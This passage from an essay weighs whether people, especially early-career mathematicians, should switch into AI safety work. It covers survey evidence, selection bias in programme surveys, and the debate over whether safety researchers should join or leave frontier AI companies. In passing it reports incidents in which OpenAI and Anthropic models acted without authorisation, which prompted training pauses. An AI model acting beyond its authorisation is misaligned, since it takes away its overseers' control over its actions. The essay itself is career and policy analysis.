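Most early-career mathematicians still have their posts, but many are less sure that they will stay in the profession. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Asked whether their probability of continuing in academic mathematics had risen or fallen over the previous couple of months, 69.9% of the 266 who answered said it had fallen.

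The survey spread through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, and Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as an informal temperature check. Mathematicians upset about AI may have been more eager to reply. The question measured only the direction of the change, so a fall from 80% to 75% counted the same as one from 50% to 5%. But nearly everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems, and some respondents may have become gloomier since.

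Some respondents feared that universities would cut jobs. One imagined an administrator choosing between paying $2,000 for a professor's AI use and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. Others expected to enjoy mathematics less if AI did most of the proving. Both groups would give up less by leaving than they would have a year earlier.

This can make it sensible to try for an AI safety job without making success any more likely. Suppose a postdoc has a 20% chance of a permanent academic post, which is worth $1 million more to her over a career than an ordinary job in industry. If she leaves to apply for AI safety posts, she has a 10% chance of getting one, which she values at $1.5 million more than the industry job. Staying is worth $200,000 on average and leaving is worth $150,000, so she should stay. If AI halves her academic prospects, staying is worth only $100,000 and she should leave, even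 though she would still have a 90% chance of ending up in industry.

Other mathematicians can make the same calculation. If enough of them leave to double the number of applicants for the same AI safety posts, her chance of getting one falls to 5%, leaving is worth $75,000, and she should stay after all. A decline in one profession can therefore send many people towards a field that has no more posts than before.

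There is little sign so far of a rush into AI safety. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the written comments. In the careers section, one respondent mentioned AI safety, as a move to consider if they became worried enough about the risk and believed they could make a difference. Neither condition depends on the academic job market. Another respondent planned to carry on with mathematics but be ready to change careers later, which keeps the academic option open and gives up almost nothing.

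The people in the three accounts also had less to lose than most professionals. The developer was sick of programming, Marais was worried about what AI was doing to web design, and the planner was tired of his job and close to retirement. A commenter suggested that someone in the planner's position could do more good by staying in his career and donating. The planner agreed that this might achieve more, sooner, but he wanted to be personally involved. These accounts are little evidence of whether trying to switch would be worth it for someone whose old work was still going well.

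### The people who drop out of sight

People who give up on AI safety stop reading its forums and newsletters, where researchers recruit survey respondents. Suppose 1,000 people answer a call and 100 of them find work in the field. If a survey gets responses from 40% of those who succeeded and 5% of those who didn't, it will have 40 responses from the first group and 45 from the second. Nearly half of the respondents will have succeeded, although the true rate was one in ten.

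Readers could at least spot the problem if programmes published response rates, but *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that only two of 17 give one for the surveys behind their claims. None has compared its participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. AI Safety Camp is the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the least favourable estimate. It runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, so lack of money evidently doesn't explain why better-funded programmes haven't done the same. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, publishes a figure for graduates who find impactful jobs, but no such assessment.

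Even a survey that reached everyone would need a comparison with similar people who stayed in their old jobs to show what switching did. The Canadian developer, whose attempt failed, was already burnt out before it began and might have been worse off after another three years of programming. The planner succeeded, but somebody else might have run operations at MATS just as well while he donated money. Burnout figures for people in AI safety need the same comparison.

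No survey isolates the effect of being urged to switch. The planner started after conversations with his son. Marais saw a video about AI risk that an algorithm recommended, and the developer first became frightened when OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Some of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* cited general news about AI and job losses in government, charities and technology companies. Any of these people might also have heard a call to switch, and even they would find it hard to say how much difference it made.

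A randomised experiment could show what happens to people who try to switch. An organisation with a large mailing list could send an appeal to half of a random sample and an ordinary newsletter to the other half, then contact everyone two years later. If the appeal raised the share who tried to switch from 1% to 1.5%, the researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. The 80,000 Hours newsletter has more than enough subscribers for that. Comparing jobs, income and health would take a larger sample, because so few people in either group would have tried to switch, and the researchers would probably have to pay people to reply. But they would have the names of those who tried and gave up, because they would have drawn the sample before sending the appeal.

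## Whether recruits end up strengthening AI companies

Some critics worry more about the recruits who succeed than those who fail, because many of the most sought-after jobs in AI safety are at the companies building the most powerful AI. In May 2023 Ryan Kidd of MATS listed complaints about rapid recruitment. One was that it encouraged "talent that ends up furthering capabilities", that is, making AI systems more powerful, whatever the effect on safety. Kidd considered this a real and important concern.

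Recruits could strengthen a company by moving into capabilities work. They could also strengthen it while staying on the safety team, by making products easier to release or by making the company look more responsible than it is.

### How many recruits move into capabilities work

The few published figures suggest that most fellowship alumni stay out of capabilities work. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. About half were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing independent alignment research. Only one person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". MATS also described two others who chose that answer but replied too late to be included in the statistics. Including them raises the share to about 4%, if there were no other late replies.

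Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text and gains many of its abilities. One of those two also did alignment work, and the third person was helping start-ups that were meant to improve safety. More than half of the alumni didn't answer, and people who build more powerful models have some reason to avoid a survey from a safety programme.

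Other estimates are higher. Christopher Clay, who looked up 647 former fellows, told a reader that about 30 of them (4.5%) were at leading AI companies but not explicitly on safety teams, though some probably do policy or security work. Someone at MATS commented that there were eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job, compared with 35 for every one in the 2024 survey.

These shares may be low partly because the companies turned people down. Most fellows in MATS's 2024 extension programme wanted to join a leading AI company, but MATS found "no clear successes" among those who had planned to. The companies have hired many people since then. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows safety staff for several years and counts how many move to product or capabilities teams. That figure would be the most useful evidence for this part of the argument.

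Whether recruitment does net harm also depends on how much good or harm each recruit does, which even an accurate count of recruits wouldn't show. If eight people go into safety for every one who goes into capabilities, recruitment does net harm only if a capabilities recruit does more than eight times as much harm as a safety recruit does good. The commenter from MATS thought that one typical new safety researcher probably offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, and that ten was also a reasonable guess. On either estimate, the good would far outweigh the harm. But this assumes that the safety researchers do good, and anyone who thinks that company safety teams speed up dangerous products will count many of them as part of the harm.

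### When safety research helps a company release a product

Safety research has already helped create a very successful product. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way of teaching AI systems what people want. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. The same method turned language models into chatbots that companies could sell.

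In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argued that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building those abilities. Ellen also thought safety researchers couldn't catch up while other engineers kept making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the world. Ellen had heard third-hand that Google was making some DeepMind safety researchers spend part of their time preparing its Gemini model for release, but couldn't confirm it.

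The dispute is mainly about prosaic alignment, which means making today's kinds of AI model behave as intended. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, summarises both sides. Opponents say the techniques probably won't work on a superintelligence, but that companies can't release a model without them, so the research speeds up the companies without making anyone safer. They also say it may prevent the kind of minor disaster that could persuade governments to stop AI development. Supporters reply that the research might teach us how to align a superintelligence. They say it should at least let people safely use models one or two generations more advanced than they otherwise could, and that those models can help with further alignment research.

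Both effects can occur at the same company. A safety team's work makes a release less dangerous if the company would have released the model whatever the team found, but brings the release forward if the company would have waited for a fix. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. A safety researcher who finds the cause of such an incident also helps to end the pause, which is good if the fix will work on the next model but bad if it only hides the fault.

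The argument about minor disasters is harder to accept because safety researchers can't control how severe an accident will be. They would have to leave faults unfixed and hope that the resulting accident was bad enough to change policy but not catastrophic.

### Reputation and job adverts

Ellen also argues that visible safety work helps companies to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. One well-known example of the recruiting effect is Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Antonin (2026) says in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety. He resigned in September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic gained a capabilities researcher through its reputation, but he was already doing that work for a competitor, so his move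 may not have sped up AI development as a whole.

Career advisers can add to a company's reputation by listing its jobs. In May 2023 Ellen wrote to 80,000 Hours to complain that its job board listed jobs at AI companies, several of which had little to do with safety. 80,000 Hours removed one, a software engineering job on a team that handled human feedback data, because it looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advert. Little else had changed nine months later, according to Ellen. The board still included jobs such as prompt engineer and IT support, which 80,000 Hours described as handpicked to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems.

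A member of its staff replied that for some readers a job at an AI company could be the best next step, even one outside safety. He pointed to an article that told readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before working for an organisation that might do great harm. Ellen answered that people could go straight from the job board to an application without seeing the article. She suggested putting a link to the article's section on reducing the harm just above the button that opens each advert. That would have taken almost no effort, and it is hard to see a good reason not to do it. Newer advice from 80,000 Hours addresses company employees directly.

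### Leaving or staying

In the autumn of 2026 the argument shifted from job adverts to people already working at the companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the evaluator METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who want to do right but feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take over if their companies stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

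In October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the leading companies (Bengio, 2026). He grants that researchers have good reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that company safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He adds that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to carry on with work he loved.

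Bengio's letter is itself a call to switch. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells readers that it lacks time "and people like you". He therefore has an interest in researchers following his advice, but LawZero also has room for a few of those who do.

Scott Alexander disagreed with the growing number of people who held that safety-minded staff should quit. He called their position SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". It applies to companies and countries as well as employees, and holds that employees should leave whether they work on capabilities or alignment. As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would most like a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, Alexander argues, a good outcome depends on the leading companies having people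 who take alignment seriously, and those people would leave if they followed SURA.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, accepts that the world should prepare for both outcomes but doubts that this means each employee should. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% without a global pause and 10% with one, and a pause has a 20% chance of happening. If by staying a group of safety researchers could cut the no-pause risk by 0.3 percentage points, they would lower the overall risk by 0.24 points, because the chance of no pause is 80%. They should leave if doing so would raise the chance of a pause by more than 0.8 points.

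Coxon's letter drew more than 115 million views, and lawmakers began calling for regulation. A quiet resignation surely wouldn't get that response, and later letters like Coxon's will get less attention. People who leave can also keep reducing the risk without interruption, as Benton hopes to at METR, so they need less reason to leave.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacks the plan Alexander wants to keep available in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under that plan, the companies that care most about alignment widen their lead, pause among themselves when AI is about to become truly dangerous, and release a safe system just before anyone else catches up. Buterin says this amounts to racing, since everyone in a race can believe they are the good side. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that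 he opposes war but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace's preferred analogy is a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a rival's.

The two analogies differ over whether a careful company defends people from a danger or adds to it. Both could be partly true of the same company, so the kind of job a recruit takes matters. Improving pretraining speeds up the race whichever company wins, while testing models for deception may not. Alexander's definition of SURA does not distinguish between the two kinds of work.

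A company could also stop capabilities research without losing its safety staff. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that does this, moves its capabilities researchers to alignment and products, and resumes if its competitors don't follow. That plan needs a large safety team, so people can favour a unilateral pause without favouring resignations from safety jobs.

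### If somebody else would take the job

Yair Halberstadt argues in an essay from late November that people who care about extinction should stop turning down alignment jobs at AI companies. He says plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if a worried candidate refuses, an equally good one who doesn't care about extinction will accept, and the company won't slow down at all. He adds that a worried candidate who joins can influence decisions from inside and can later resign, which gets far more attention than never having applied.

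A commenter called RationalElf pointed out that the same premise supports refusing the job. If someone else would do it equally well, the alignment team loses nothing when a worried candidate goes elsewhere, and that candidate can do something that wouldn't otherwise get done. This is the displacement problem from MacKinlay's model. Halberstadt answered that the replacement would be as talented but would choose different work, concentrating on getting the current model released even if nobody learned anything from the research about more advanced models.

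Suppose managers at an AI company decide four-fifths of what a safety researcher does and she chooses the rest. If her replacement would be equally able, she adds a fifth of a year of useful research for each year in the job. At an independent organisation that would otherwise have left its post empty, she adds a whole year. If that organisation had a 50% chance of finding someone as good, she would add half a year on average, two and a half times as much as at the company.

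RationalElf thinks such organisations exist, and describes METR and Encode as short of talent and probably more useful per person than most company alignment teams. Halberstadt largely concedes this. Although his title suggests a much broader argument, his advice is for people who wouldn't otherwise work in AI safety. His own alternative is an ordinary software job, and compared with that, a fifth of a year is a gain.

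Another problem is that the argument may also support taking capabilities jobs. Someone commenting on Ellen's post argued that worried people should probably take these jobs too, because they would see more of what a company was building and their warnings would be harder to dismiss than a safety researcher's. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a plea for staff to quit, said much the same about people already doing capabilities research. Halberstadt thinks taking such a job is a mistake, but admits that he can't fully explain why his reasoning doesn't recommend it.

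Replacements are rarely identical. If a recruit is 10% more productive than the person who would otherwise have the job, she adds 10% to the job's effects, good or bad. So the excuse that somebody else would do the job is weakest for the exceptional people that broad appeals hope to find. RationalElf also believes that companies sometimes leave alignment posts empty or fill them with clearly weaker candidates. If so, a strong recruit adds much more than a fifth of a year to the safety work, and also adds more to any harm that work does.

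Displacement also works differently when many people act together. One refusal changes nothing, but if several hundred of the best candidates refused safety jobs, companies would have to hire people who were less able, less worried about AI risk, or both. Ellen would welcome that, since it would show the public that the field no longer endorsed these companies. But safety teams would suffer the immediate loss. A boycott of capabilities jobs is a better way to slow a company down.

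*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge. Employees would promise to stop advancing AI for at least K months if at least N people at every leading company signed the same promise. They could take leave or work only on safety projects. Because people at every leading company would stop, no company would gain on the rest. Companies would struggle to replace hundreds of experienced researchers within a few months.

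### When values change what gets done

Worrying about AI risk changes what an employee does mainly when the job leaves room for choice. A researcher who picks her own projects can study faults that will matter in more powerful models. Somebody deciding whether a test result is alarming enough to delay a release may have even more influence, because reasonable people could disagree about the decision. An engineer whose manager assigns the tasks and measures the results will do roughly the same work whatever he believes.

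Speaking up also depends on values, but caring about a danger doesn't guarantee it. RationalElf's impression is that most people on company alignment teams don't speak up loudly, though some do and have a huge impact. Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own work safe. Pay gives them another reason to keep quiet. Coxon missed out on his shares by leaving two months before he would have received them. One opponent of company jobs also expects companies to share their most sensitive information only with senior staff, so a newcomer who plans to raise the alarm may never see anything worth reporting.

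There is also some evidence that employees influence the companies. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down, if that became necessary. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed, which made it easier for employees to sign. By September the number had passed 1,300, and Fortune described the training pauses as partly a response to the statement. But the incidents themselves gave the companies an obvious reason to pause, and both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

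Halberstadt suggests that people who join should first state publicly what would make them resign, so that their friends can hold them to it. This is sensible for anybody who expects their values to matter, because it is much easier to set the limit before they have a salary, colleagues and unvested shares. The limit has to be specific, such as "if it releases a model that its own safety team voted to hold back", because a person could argue with themselves for years about whether a company has become reckless.

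### Whether there are enough jobs elsewhere

These objections don't apply to switching to a university, a government or a nonprofit, and nonprofits employ most of the former fellows Clay found still working in AI safety. Someone can therefore accept everything Bengio says about the companies and still urge people to work on AI safety, as Bengio does.

But the average fellow's job doesn't show where the next recruit will go. Even if 70 of every 100 people in the field work outside the companies, every extra recruit who finds a job will find it at a company if the outside employers have no vacancies left. Growth of 30% from the 2025 headcount would create about 330 posts in a year, far too few for the 2,000 or more people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026. Meanwhile, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. So for ordinary research jobs, a general call could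 well push people towards the companies, even if the person making it tells them not to go there.

People with scarcer skills, such as programme managers and grantmakers, are in a better position. Some researchers may also have more options outside industry than they think. David Krueger told Transformer that many believe they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models, but access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

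New institutions can add jobs outside AI companies. Tsimerman, for example, co-founded an institute after first planning to join OpenAI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, according to Bengio. If a quarter of that went on staff who cost $250,000 a year each, it would pay for 40 people for five years. That would be a large staff for one organisation, but far fewer people than are finishing fellowships. People who oppose company jobs therefore have a particular reason to fund jobs elsewhere before calling for more researchers.

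Recruits who find no safety job may also strengthen AI companies. A mathematician who spends a year learning machine learning but gets no offer from safety employers has a skill that AI companies will pay for, and may have no academic post to return to. If the companies have as many good applicants as Halberstadt says, each such person adds little to the pace of AI. But alumni surveys would miss most of the people who take this route, because they cover only those who got into a fellowship.
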